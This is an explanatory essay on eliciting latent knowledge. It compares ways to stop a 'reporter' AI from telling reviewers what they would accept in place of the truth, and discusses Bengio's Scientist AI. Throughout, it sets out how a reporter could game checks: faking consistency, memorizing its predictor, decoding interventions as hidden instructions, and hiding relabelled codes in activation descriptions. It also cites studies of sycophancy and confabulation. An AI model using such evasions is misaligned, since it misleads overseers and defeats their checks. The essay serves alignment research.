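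An equivalent problem seems quite likely to occur in a laboratory. Suppose the predictor can tell from a compound's family that the optical reading will fall to 60. If reviewers accept "the drug works" whenever a reading falls that far, the predictor can already tell what their verdict will be. Working out whether the compound lowers the marker or absorbs light may take much more calculation, which the predictor needs to forecast the mass spectrometer's result. A reporter penalized for every step of computation would do better to stop early and write "the drug works". Using planted compounds in training would penalize this shortcut, but only for known kinds of disturbance.

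Contest entrants suggested other ways to use the difference between early and late results. One was to penalize the reporter for the number of internal values it reads. The Alignment Research Center found that this has much the same weakness, because it may take fewer values to determine what people will believe than what is true.

Another idea was to have the reporter read a small, fixed set of values for each question. This could work if the predictor always stored the same kind of fact in the same place. But a predictor might keep a running list of claims in some internal language, with each claim's position depending on when the predictor added it. The reporter would then have to choose where in the list to look, which would also let it stop early.

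Others proposed training many reporters, each on a random selection of the predictor's values, hoping that some selections would allow translation but not simulation. Suppose each selection keeps 99 per cent of the values, the translator needs 200 particular values and the simulator needs two others. About 13 per cent of the selections contain everything the translator needs, but 98 per cent of those also contain what the simulator needs, so training could still produce the simulator from them.

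If Christiano and colleagues had to protect a real system at short notice, they would train reporters with many combinations of penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that simulates people will probably fail by reporting that everything is fine, so a single warning deserves attention. A laboratory could do the same and run the second instrument whenever one of twenty reporters reports "assay disturbance". The argument fails if developers reward the reporters for being alarming or simply for disagreeing.

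### The cost of writing a theory

Like the complexity penalty, the time penalty works best on a single narrow question. When the simulator writes a theory, it can reuse the same inference for every claim. In the example with 30 hypotheses, one search through the combinations gives it all the information it needs about the sample, while the translator may have to look up each claim separately. At a billion operations per claim, the translator loses its advantage after about 1,070 claims. Few theories are that long, but a theory meant to cover a whole field could be.

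Putting the claims into readable prose also takes time. If the two reporters' theories are equally long, this adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect which is lower. An honest theory may need more words, though, because it has to define concepts that reviewers don't have. Suppose each word takes 10 billion operations. The trillion or so operations that the translator saves on inference are then enough for about 107 extra words. If the honest theory needs 200 more words than "the drug works", the penalty favours the simulator even on cases hard enough to make it check every combination.

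Developers could avoid this by counting computation time only until the reporter has chosen its claims, and having a separate program turn them into prose. There is some evidence that language models also separate these stages. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that a model's intermediate layers already encode numerical facts, while the words that express them appear mostly in later layers. The writing program could still drift towards what reviewers like, but people can compare its prose with a fixed list of claims, which is much easier than judging a theory from scratch.

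The penalty should also exclude the time it takes to work out a theory's consequences. Otherwise it would favour rough approximations over theories such as quantum mechanics, which, as *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out, is short to write down but hard to simulate.

### Early and late results in language models

How early a predictor works out "what reviewers will accept" depends on what developers trained it to forecast. If it learned only from assay readings, a human simulator would have to start from the predicted reading and work through the reviewers' reasoning itself, so the downstream penalty should work fairly well.

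A predictor trained on scientific papers is different because it forecasts what scientists write, including the conclusions they accept. It may retrieve a familiar conclusion long before it could compute whether that conclusion holds for a new compound. But scientists' acceptance of a truly new theory may depend on how well it fits the evidence, in which case the predictor could compute their verdict late.

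Experiments on *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, give some indirect evidence. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user stated a wrong opinion. They copied the model's internal state, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether the correct answer returned.

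In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. In a control that swapped the letters attached to two of the answers instead of adding an opinion, copying had almost no effect until layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. The user's opinion therefore enters the final calculation about five layers before the model starts to retrieve an answer, and it influences which answer the model retrieves. Switching off a small set of early components that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed the model's accuracy on plain questions. In the two other models the researchers tested, the signal was spread across more components.

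Chen and colleagues' finding is compatible with an earlier one that seemed to show the opposite. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, reported that a similar Llama model shifts towards the user's wrong answer only around layers 16 to 19. They measured this by reading each layer's state as though it were the model's final output. Chen and colleagues got much the same result with that method, and they point out that it can't detect information that isn't yet in the form of an answer.

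As in the robber example, information about what a person believes arrives before the model has worked out the answer. But here the user had stated the opinion in the prompt, so the model only had to copy it. A reporter usually has to infer what reviewers would think of a new theory, which could take many more steps.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence about the order. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a Llama model's internal states to distinguish rejecting, neutral and sycophantic cases. The classifiers were about 95 per cent accurate at layer 5 and about as accurate at every later layer tested. In models that reason step by step before answering, however, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predicted sycophancy from the prompt with only 55 to 68 per cent accuracy, which rose by 8 to 18 percentage points during the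 reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) examined two signals in models, one for knowledge of whether a mathematical problem is solvable and one for the model's stated answer about it. Both signals were usually clearest in the middle-to-late layers, so a preference for early layers might not separate them.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing that preference in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a single layer, on Alice's examples only. A probe could match those labels by tracking either the truth or what the model was about to say, so the researchers used Bob's examples to find out which it had learned.

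Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's false answers. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95 per cent of the best layer's improvement over chance on Alice's examples. With this rule, the best probing method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, closed 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hard ones.

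That result is encouraging for reading a predictor early, and the rule needs no labels from cases where the model is untruthful. But Bob's errors followed simple rules, such as judging a statement by whether it contained a negative word, and the models learned them in a brief final stage of training. A predictor trained from the start to forecast what scientists write may represent their opinions in much earlier layers.

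## Penalizing inconsistency and reporters that would fit any predictor

A human simulator's answers may each look reasonable but be inconsistent with one another. The penalties on size and time don't compare a reporter's answers, so Christiano and colleagues suggest running the same predictor on many inputs and penalizing suspicious patterns across the answers.

Suppose a laboratory tests a compound at two slightly different doses. The higher dose turns the sample visibly yellow, and reviewers would blame the colour for the low optical reading. The lower dose causes no visible colour, but the compound still absorbs enough light to lower the reading. A human simulator writes "assay disturbance" for the first sample and "the drug works" for the second. Anyone who compares the two reports has reason to be suspicious, because such a small change in dose shouldn't change the mechanism.

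### Correlations that come from the wrong model

Other inconsistencies appear only in the statistics. Christiano and colleagues give an example using the vault, and the same percentages can be applied to the assay. Reviewers believe that 1 per cent of compounds lower the blood marker, 1 per cent disturb the assay, and the two are independent. Either effect alone lowers the reading to 60, so reviewers expect a low reading from about 2 per cent of compounds. The predictor has learned that 49 per cent of compounds in one chemical family disturb the assay, and it forecasts low readings for about half the family. Reviewers can tell which compounds belong to the family but don't know that membership matters.

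For each low reading, the human simulator works back to a cause using the reviewers' beliefs. They consider the two causes equally common, so it reports each about half the time. It almost never reports both, because one cause is enough to explain the reading. The direct translator reports what the predictor inferred. Across the whole family, the reports add up as follows:

| Reporter | Drug works | Assay disturbance | Both | Both, if independent |
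|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1% | 49% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

According to the simulator's reports, a quarter of these compounds work and a quarter disturb the assay, but hardly any do both. Reviewers know of no chemical reason for this pattern. It arises because the low readings come from the predictor's model, while the causes come from the reviewers' model. Real causes can also be negatively correlated, but whenever the predictor expects more low readings than the reviewers do, the simulator's reports will show a stronger negative correlation than the translator's.

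To penalize such patterns, developers choose a question with a fixed list of answers, ask the reporter that question on many inputs, and count the answers. A person judges how plausible the resulting distribution is, and the less plausible it is, the higher the loss. (The Scientist AI also constrains the probabilities of related statements.) Most random questions would reveal nothing, so developers need to search for useful ones. Christiano and colleagues would rely on highly skilled people to devise these questions, as they would for hard training cases.

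### Learning to look consistent

A reporter trained this way has to win what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game", which takes more than imitating reviewers one case at a time. The penalty fails if the reporter can win by cheating and cheating takes less computation than translating.

In the assay example, the simulator could cheat by reporting that 28.9 per cent of the family work, 28.9 per cent disturb the assay and 8.4 per cent do both. These figures pass the check because they are consistent with independence and account for every low reading. But they greatly overstate how many of the drugs work; the predictor's estimate is 1 per cent. If the check penalizes only negative correlations, a simulator that reports "both" even more often could look more consistent than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this is fatal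 to the approach.

They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. In practice, people choosing between consistent stories also rely on other preferences, such as expecting a simple model that has worked so far to keep working.

It is less clear whether cheating takes little computation. The reporter has to find out where the reviewers' expectations are wrong, and in which direction. It could do this by running the predictor on many compounds, or by running a smaller model that is only somewhat better than the reviewers'. Suppose the reviewers' model has size N, the smaller model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. If computation is proportional to size, a million runs of the smaller model take 1/500,000 of the computation of one run of the predictor.

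The best reason to hope that consistency checks will work is that developers can choose at random which inputs to compare. When the reporter answers a question about one compound, it doesn't know which others will be checked, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers, who try to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. A verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because provers who lie must keep their answers consistent without knowing what the other was asked. The comparison doesn't guarantee that the checks will work on reporters, but it shows why consistency might be hard to fake. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument that cheating would be easy "very far from watertight".

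They were most excited about a vaguer idea, examining *why* a reporter is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A translator's answers might meet this expectation because the predictor has one artificial neuron for each fact and a strong connection between them, while a simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for stories that people find consistent. If developers could trace these reasons automatically, they could penalize consistency that originates in the reporter. Nobody has yet defined a "reason" precisely enough to put it in a loss function.

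### One theory for all the data

A written theory provides some consistency even without a penalty for inconsistency. If a reporter has to write one theory for both the yellow sample and the clear one, it can't attribute their readings to different mechanisms without saying when each applies. A theory of the whole chemical family would also have to state how many of the family's compounds work and how many disturb the assay, which would make the odd correlation explicit. This advantage disappears if the reporter can write a new theory for each data set.

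But a fixed theory also makes it easier to keep a false story consistent. The two provers struggle because they have to invent matching answers separately, whereas people who derive every answer from the same text will agree even if the text is false. A false theory can then be exposed only by conflicts with the predictor's forecasts, and the reporter can remove these by adding exceptions.

Suppose the laboratory buys four more instruments that don't depend on light, and the predictor forecasts a reading of 100 from each. "The drug works" implies a reading of 60, so it needs an exception for each instrument, such as "the compound raises this instrument's readings by 40". As in the complexity example, "the drug works" takes 40 bits to write and "assay disturbance" takes 60. Each exception takes another 25 bits. To find it, the reporter has to compare its theory with 50 forecasts, which take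 a billion operations each. Each exception also reduces by a quarter the chance that reviewers accept the theory. All these figures are invented.

| Exceptions to "the drug works" | Length (bits) | Operations to find them | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 65 | 50 billion | 0.60 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 billion | 0.45 |
| 3 | 115 | 150 billion | 0.34 |
| 4 | 140 | 200 billion | 0.25 |

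The true theory, "assay disturbance", needs no exceptions. Its chance of acceptance is 0.30, and the direct translator can find it with a lookup of about a billion operations. A single exception makes the false theory, "the drug works", longer than the true one. After four exceptions, reviewers prefer "assay disturbance", so even a human simulator would write it. The laboratory then gets a true theory from a reporter that still chooses theories by their chance of acceptance. The same reporter could write "the drug works" for the next compound if fewer instruments had tested it.

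For familiar instruments, a reporter can also avoid the computation in the table. If the same conflict comes up often in training, the reporter can store the exception in its weights, which makes it slightly larger but saves the 50 billion operations. Training therefore has to penalize both size and time, or the reporter will reduce whichever one is penalized by increasing the other.

Worse, a single general exception, such as "the compound adds 40 to every reading that doesn't depend on light," can replace all the separate ones. If stating this exception takes 35 bits, the false theory has 75 bits, only 15 more than the true one, no matter how many instruments the laboratory buys. The prior on length still makes the false theory about 33,000 times less probable than the true one. But both theories imply the same reading on every instrument, so further readings can't provide evidence for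 one over the other.

If a high marker causes an illness, "the drug works" implies that patients will recover, while "assay disturbance" implies that they won't. Defending "the drug works" when patients don't recover would require an exception about the illness as well. Reviewers should therefore prefer to ask the predictor about different kinds of consequences, since one exception can cover any number of similar consequences.

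### Penalizing reporters that fit too many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. Those nodes could stand for anything in another predictor, so the translator's answer there would be nonsense. A human simulator needs only the observations, so it works with any predictor that presents them in the same way.

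Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing this flexibility. Combined with the penalty on size, the quantity to minimize is

loss on the labels + λ × (size of the reporter + log₂ of the number of predictors it works with)

A reporter "works with" a predictor if people find its answers plausible given that predictor's forecasts. The logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with is the number of bits needed to pick out the real one. A translator contains much information about how its predictor represents the world, so it leaves fewer bits to specify. The hope is that this saving makes up for the translator's greater size.

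In the layers example, the translator became larger than the simulator when the predictor's concepts lay four layers below ours. At that depth the translator took 10 million bits and the simulator took 2 million. Suppose the predictor takes 50 million bits to describe and the translator supplies 9.5 million of them. The middle column of the table below adds the size of each reporter to the bits still needed to specify this predictor. The last column does the same for a predictor that takes only 100,000 bits to describe.

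| Reporter | Total for complex predictor (millions of bits) | Total for simple predictor (millions of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10 + 40.5 = 50.5 | at least 10 |
| Human simulator | 2 + 50 = 52 | 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 |
| Human simulator with the predictor memorized | 52 + 0 = 52 | 2.1 + 0 = 2.1 |

The last row is the counterexample. A human simulator can memorize the predictor it is meant to work with, check a few randomly chosen details before each answer, and produce nonsense if they don't match. It works with exactly one predictor, so it has the lowest possible specificity penalty. A time penalty won't prevent this because the checks take hardly any time. A size penalty will prevent it if the predictor is complicated, because memorizing the predictor adds as many bits as it saves. With the simple predictor, there is little to memorize, and the translator can't save more than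 100,000 bits however much it reveals.

Nobody can count all the compatible predictors, so the proposed algorithm searches for the simplest one that would work with the reporter. The penalty grows with the gap in complexity between that predictor and the real one. The search has to exclude trivial predictors that predict with certainty that nothing interesting will happen, because almost any reporter works with those. The reporter could also learn to make the search difficult.

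Some contest entrants proposed extending the penalty to reporters that developers could easily *modify* to work with many predictors, which would catch the memorizing simulator. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could be scrambled so thoroughly that adapting it would be as hard as training a new one. The same scrambling would defeat proposals to detect simulators by how useful their internal calculations are for predicting human behaviour.

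The idea may be more useful as a test than as a penalty. A laboratory could train a second predictor on the same data from a different random start and attach the old reporter to it. If the reporter still writes sensible theories without retraining, it may be reading only the forecasts. This would be weak evidence, because two predictors trained on the same data might represent some facts in the same way. But if developers never trained the reporter against the test, training would not reward it for memorizing its predictor.

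### Simple rules and a vast world

The memorizing simulator needs a predictor that is short to describe but so large that it is hard to translate. Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to show that such a predictor is possible. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor considers possible histories of the whole grid that obey these rules, discards those that conflict with the observations, and forecasts from the rest.

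The people in this world see only the totals for large blocks. They have catch-all categories as well as objects such as "D". They call a region they can't make sense of "Active", and they know from experience that at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming "Stable" and a 2 per cent chance of emitting a "D".

The predictor's rules fit in a few lines of code, so a simulator can memorize them while adding very little to its length. The translator still has to store every object's pattern. If each pattern had a million cells, 20 patterns could take up to 20 million bits, and knowing them would barely shorten a description of the three rules. A predictor that models a cell in the body atom by atom would have the same structure, with a few laws and an enormous number of atoms.

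The example leaves out the starting state. A real predictor must also encode which arrangements of atoms are likely, including those that make up people and laboratories, and that takes many bits. This might restore some of the translator's advantage. Christiano and colleagues doubt it, because a simulator describes the human part of the world just as well as a translator does, but they say the question isn't completely settled.

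### Prize proposals applied to theories

Rewarding more variable answers is the easiest of the 2022 contest's proposals to defeat, because a reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed. In the correlation example, the human simulator already has to pick one of two equally plausible causes for each low reading, and picking at random would produce the proportions reviewers expect.

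Another proposal tests a theory's causal claims directly. Developers pick one claim, such as "the compound absorbs light", and make the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to deny it. They then rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation and check whether the reporter's other claims have changed plausibly. If the compound doesn't absorb light, the optical reading should return to 100. This test looks well suited to theories, which largely describe what would happen if something were different.

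The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that checks one small part of the predictor's state for tampering. If it finds none, it simulates people as usual. Otherwise, it treats the altered values as a coded instruction, such as "suppose there is no absorption", and simulates what people would conclude on that assumption. Changing these values is a smaller intervention than changing the predictor's real representation of absorption, so the search selects the smaller change. The reporter then passes every test without using the predictor's causal knowledge.

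Some entrants wanted to reward reports that help people predict future observations. A human simulator also earns this reward, because it starts from the predictor's forecast and gives the explanation that people would give for it. For example, reviewers who read "the drug works" will correctly expect an optical reading of 60.

Others propose having the predictor hand part of its work to a second AI that reasons with human concepts, so that describing the situation accurately would reduce the predictor's own computation. But the predictor might reduce it further by describing a fictitious situation. In the Alignment Research Center's example, the predictor's "theory" describes a nonexistent computer in the corner of the room that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs and whose output determines what happens next. The second AI would then do that calculation to work out the computer's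 output.

Human simulators trained on the same reviewers will agree with one another, so requiring several reporters to agree doesn't provide the independent check that replication does. Training in simulated worlds, where developers know the true mechanisms, avoids the need for reviewers, but it works only if honesty carries over to the real world. Developers can't yet simulate a wide enough range of realistic worlds to make that likely.

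Other proposals train the reporter on increasingly careful judgments and extrapolate to a perfect judge. For theories, the judges might range from a reviewer with an hour to a research institute with ten years. However, the reporter may learn to imitate a judge only somewhat better than the best one in training. Labelling each judgment with its level of care prevents this, since the reporter then has to reproduce the mistakes at every level, but its behaviour at a level that no real judge has reached is unknown. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* applies a similar method to language models, training them with oversight of varying quality and then asking for the verdict of an "ideal" evaluator.

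### Reports that another AI can use

The proposal with the most evidence rewards reports from which another AI can reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's main worry in 2022 was that such reports could contain a code hidden in claims that no observation can test, such as claims about what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

Researchers have since built systems that work this way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's *activations* (its internal values at some point in the computation) and a third to rebuild the activations from the description. The describing model gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The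 researchers keep it readable by starting from models trained on ordinary summaries and penalizing drift from that starting point.

The descriptions contain real information. In one experiment, AI agents that had not seen a model's training data used them to identify a motive the model had been trained to hide. But the descriptions also contain many made-up details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false claims reliably.

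More training doesn't solve this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions contained more useful information, but also more unsupported claims and badly written passages. In the four systems that Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. Yet a judge who saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A different reward, which scores how well a description captures the whole range of activations compatible with it, slowed the growth of unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed one extension that reduces false claims and another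 that uses several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some kinds of auditing.

A high reconstruction score can't guarantee a truthful report. Suppose a reporter swaps "the drug works" and "assay disturbance" wherever they occur, and the reconstructing AI learns to swap them back. The score stays the same, but every human reader is misled. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this for any consistent relabelling.

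Denamganaï also tested whether readers can use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. A language model acting as judge closed only 12 per cent of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score for one system, and about 25 per cent for another. When given the conversation itself, it closed 92 to 100 per cent. Hidden codes were not the main cause of the low scores, since for one of the two systems, an outside model that had never trained with the describing model read the descriptions just as well as the model that had.

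The test closest to a theory was about whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Denamganaï attributes the poor results to a reward that doesn't require descriptions to rule out close alternatives. A laboratory could reward this by having the second AI choose between "assay disturbance" and "the drug works" based on the report, but the laboratory would need compounds whose mechanism it already knew.

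## Separating claims from facts in the training data

The penalties described so far leave the training labels unchanged. If reviewers write "the drug works" about a compound that only interferes with the assay, that verdict is treated as correct, and developers rely on another term in the loss to favour honesty. The Scientist AI instead changes the label to record that the reviewers *said* the drug works, which is true whether or not it works.

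Bengio and colleagues call this step *contextualization*. It lets a user ask what reviewers would conclude about a drug separately from what is true of the drug. The human simulator's answer then belongs to the first question. The hard part is getting the system to answer the two questions differently when reviewers are wrong and no label shows the error.

### Two kinds of record

Every record in the training data has to be true, and its format shows which of two kinds it is. A *communication act* has the form "this source said X", with the venue and the date. A record in *factual syntax* states X as a fact. Bengio and colleagues reserve factual syntax in the data for direct measurements, proved statements and program outputs. Everything else becomes a communication act by default. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk hosted by the research organisation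 FAR.AI, Bengio (2025) puts even the claims in scientific papers in this category.

Communication acts let the system learn from text that is false, or that is neither true nor false. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but the record states only that the website said so in 2025. Similarly, "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is a claim about the world, although "Hello!" alone is not. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the project, gives the example that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. It is a fact that he wrote this, even though his claim is false.

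Factual syntax can also express hypotheses that are not in the training data. For example, "Compound K lowers the marker" can be written in factual syntax even when nobody knows whether it is true. The system treats the statement as a latent variable and estimates its probability. People use the same format for their questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of the system should accept questions only in this "fact mode".

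The Predictor still has to learn what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word predictions by adding up the probabilities of all the sentences that continue with a given word. A successful Scientist AI would therefore contain an excellent human simulator, which contextualization is meant to confine to questions about people.

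### One sentence from a published paper

Suppose a paper says "Compound K lowers the marker by 40 per cent", and its authors used only the optical assay. This invented example shows what should happen to the sentence:

| Stage | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | "Compound K lowers the marker by 40 per cent" | A claim that may be false |
| Training record | On 3 March 2025, the authors stated in a pharmacology journal that compound K lowers the marker by 40 per cent | Communication act; true |
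| Laboratory's data file | The optical assay read 100 before compound K and 60 after it | Factual syntax; true |
| Possible explanations | Compound K lowers the marker by 40 per cent; compound K absorbs light; the authors used no other instrument | Factual syntax; probabilities to estimate |
| A user's question | Compound K lowers the marker by 40 per cent | Factual syntax; the system returns a probability |

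During training, the Predictor estimates how likely the authors were to make their statement, given the possible explanations. After training, a user can ask about the claim directly, in factual syntax. If the user instead asks what a pharmacologist would say about compound K, the system should forecast the pharmacologist's opinion, which may differ from its answer to the direct question.

The wording of the third row matters because "the assay read 60" is a measurement, but "the marker level was 60" assumes that the assay worked. If the pipeline puts a whole database column headed "marker level" in factual syntax, the false theory enters the training data as a fact.

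Such a mistake could easily happen. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio said that engineers can choose the format for a whole source, such as a database, without checking each statement. This makes contextualization practical at the scale of the internet. He also said that scientific observations need some care, and perhaps their own syntax, because data can be noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That is plausible for scattered errors, but one mislabelled column would repeat the same error for every compound the assay had tested.

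Bengio and colleagues set out the requirements that contextualization must meet but don't give a finished algorithm. An algorithm would have to handle sentences like "Because compound K binds to the receptor, the marker fell, as earlier work predicted." This sentence makes claims about binding, the marker, what caused the fall and what other scientists had predicted, and the system might need to assess each separately. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors, and recommend checks on data quality and more cautious answers where safety is at stake. In the interview, Bengio listed releasing the pipeline among the short-term plans of LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build the Scientist AI.

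### Requirement 4.6

Mathematics and experimental science supply many records in factual syntax, but psychology, history and politics supply very few. A system could therefore learn to predict what people say about those last three subjects without ever using factual syntax for them. If a user then asked a factual question about somebody's motives, the question would be in a format the system had never had to apply to motives.

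Requirement 4.6 is meant to prevent this. Whenever a query involves a source asserting X, the Explainer, which proposes latent statements, has to include "X is true" among those it uses to explain the assertion. It can add others, such as the source's intentions. The effect on training follows from the rule for combining probabilities:

P(source says X) = P(says X | X) × P(X) + P(says X | not X) × P(not X)

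Suppose the authors would make their claim with probability 0.9 if compound K works and 0.3 if it doesn't, and the Predictor gives "compound K works" a probability of 0.5. It then forecasts the claim with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. Because this forecast depends on the probability that compound K works, training on what the authors said also adjusts that probability. As Bengio stressed in the interview, the system has to assign the claim a probability but doesn't have to accept it.

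One record can't determine that probability. The Predictor would get the same 0.6 if it gave "compound K works" a probability of 0.9 and gave a probability of 0.63 that the authors would report a working drug. It would also get 0.6 if it swapped the meanings of "works" and "doesn't work", as long as it also swapped the two conditional probabilities. Requirement 4.6 therefore ensures that the system has a statement about X and that the statement affects training, but the statement's meaning has to come from its connections to other records.

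### When a hundred papers repeat a false theory

A system that treated every claim as a fact would assign a claim higher probability each time somebody repeated it. If the system instead treated claims as communication acts, meaning records that somebody said something, repetition would count as evidence only to the extent that people would have said something different if the claim were false.

Suppose that, given the first paper and a good deal of assay data, the Predictor assigns "compound K works" a probability of 5 per cent. More papers then make the same claim. Authors who ran their own tests would make the claim with probability 0.8 if the compound works and 0.4 if it doesn't, so each of their papers doubles the odds that it works. Authors who just repeat the first paper would make the claim with probability 0.8 either way, so their papers leave the odds unchanged. In the last column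 of the table, the Predictor starts with a probability of one half that the later authors all ran their own tests and one half that they all repeated the first paper.

| Further papers making the claim | All the authors ran tests | All the authors copied | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 5% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 5% | 9.5% |

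The last column stops rising because a hundred papers making the same claim are as likely if the authors are copying as if the drug works. If *c* is the initial probability that the authors are copying, repetition can multiply the odds that the drug works by at most 1/*c*. Here *c* is one half, so the odds can at most double. If the papers' methods sections showed that nobody had run a new test, *c* would be close to 1 and the probability that the drug works would stay at about 5 per cent.

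Bengio makes the same argument about the flat Earth. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the best explanation may be that they belong to a group with shared false beliefs, since that explanation also fits everything else known about the planet. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with such claims and conclude that a contextualized system would mainly learn more about the people who make them.

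Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, questioned how much of an improvement this is, because current language models rarely endorse conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, as long as the model recognises the theory and isn't playing a believer. He thought the evidence against current models was much clearer for biases that most people share. These biases also matter more for science, because a language model can learn that the Earth isn't flat from the many people who say so, but its training data may contain nobody disputing a mistake that a whole field has made.

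The arithmetic also limits what someone could achieve by publishing thousands of fake papers, since each record shows only that somebody published a claim. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out systematic attacks on the training data or attacks on the contextualization software. A forged record in factual syntax would avoid the arithmetic because it would present the claim as a fact.

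The Predictor also has to estimate correctly how often authors run their own tests. If it overestimates this, it will mistakenly rate the false theory as true and honestly report that rating.

### What "X is true" could come to mean

Even with claims and facts separated, the system could still be a human simulator if it learned that a statement X in factual syntax means "a careful person would affirm X". The verified facts in the training data are all ones that people could verify, so this meaning fits them as well as the intended meaning, that X is true. The impossibility theorem for perfect feedback relies on a similar ambiguity.

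The training data rule out some versions of the simulated careful person. Because communication acts have dates, the system can distinguish astronomers' past belief in the planet Vulcan from what was in the sky. Program outputs rule out a person without a computer, because that person couldn't predict the output of a long calculation.

But the data don't rule out that the system has learned to judge claims as a careful person with modern instruments, a computer and access to all the records would. Like the thorough simulator in the SmartVault, this person misses disturbances that nobody has described. If such a disturbance made an ineffective drug look effective, the system would give "the drug works" a high probability, even if the Predictor had learned to allow for the disturbance when forecasting other instruments' readings.

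Bengio describes a related worst case in his FAR.AI talk. A system trained on statements that people can prove or compute might tell users only what humans would say follows from the data, and omit its further deductions. He considers this acceptable for safety because the system would leave out truths but not state falsehoods. The argument works for theorems, because what people can prove is a subset of what is true. It doesn't apply to the drug, because a careful person can be confident and wrong about it.

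For uncertain questions, Bengio proposes asking whether the posterior probability lies in a particular range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer even when the original doesn't. But a system that had learned the wrong meaning could report the range a careful person would calculate from only the explanations people have thought of.

### The argument from compression

Bengio and colleagues make two assumptions meant to exclude the wrong meaning. One, Assumption 4.10, is that with enough data, the causal models with the highest posterior probability will typically give latent facts about the world a central role in explaining the data.

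They support it with a causal argument. Facts influence what people believe, and beliefs influence what people say, so a model that includes the facts should predict statements better than one that starts from the statements themselves. A single fact, such as a property of a compound, can also explain what many sources say in very different contexts. Facts also constrain one another. If one scientist says that a drug works and another says that it doesn't, both communication acts took place, but only one of the claims can be true. Bengio added in the interview that scientific theories describe properties of the world, not who said what.

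This is a good argument against a system that merely imitates text, but it is less convincing against the careful person. The truth about compound K affects the instrument readings, the readings affect what careful people conclude, and those conclusions affect the contents of the papers. The careful person's conclusion is closer to the papers in this chain than the truth is, so it may predict them better.

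Suppose there are 200 papers on compound K, and predicting each one from the careful person's verdict rather than from the truth saves 1 bit, or 200 bits in total. But the verdict gives the wrong reading for every instrument that doesn't depend on light, and correcting for each such instrument takes 25 bits. Using the truth then takes fewer bits overall only if there are more than eight of these instruments. In a field with many papers and few independent measurements, compression could therefore favour the verdict.

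A large Predictor, however, can represent both the truth and the careful person's verdict, and use each where it predicts best. Assumption 4.10 would then hold, because the Predictor would have a variable for the truth. But the words "compound K lowers the marker" could still refer to the variable for the verdict.

### The argument from language

Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor will have *semantic coverage*: it won't confidently rule out a statement's intended meaning unless the data justify doing so. If the meaning remains unclear, the system should give a less certain answer.

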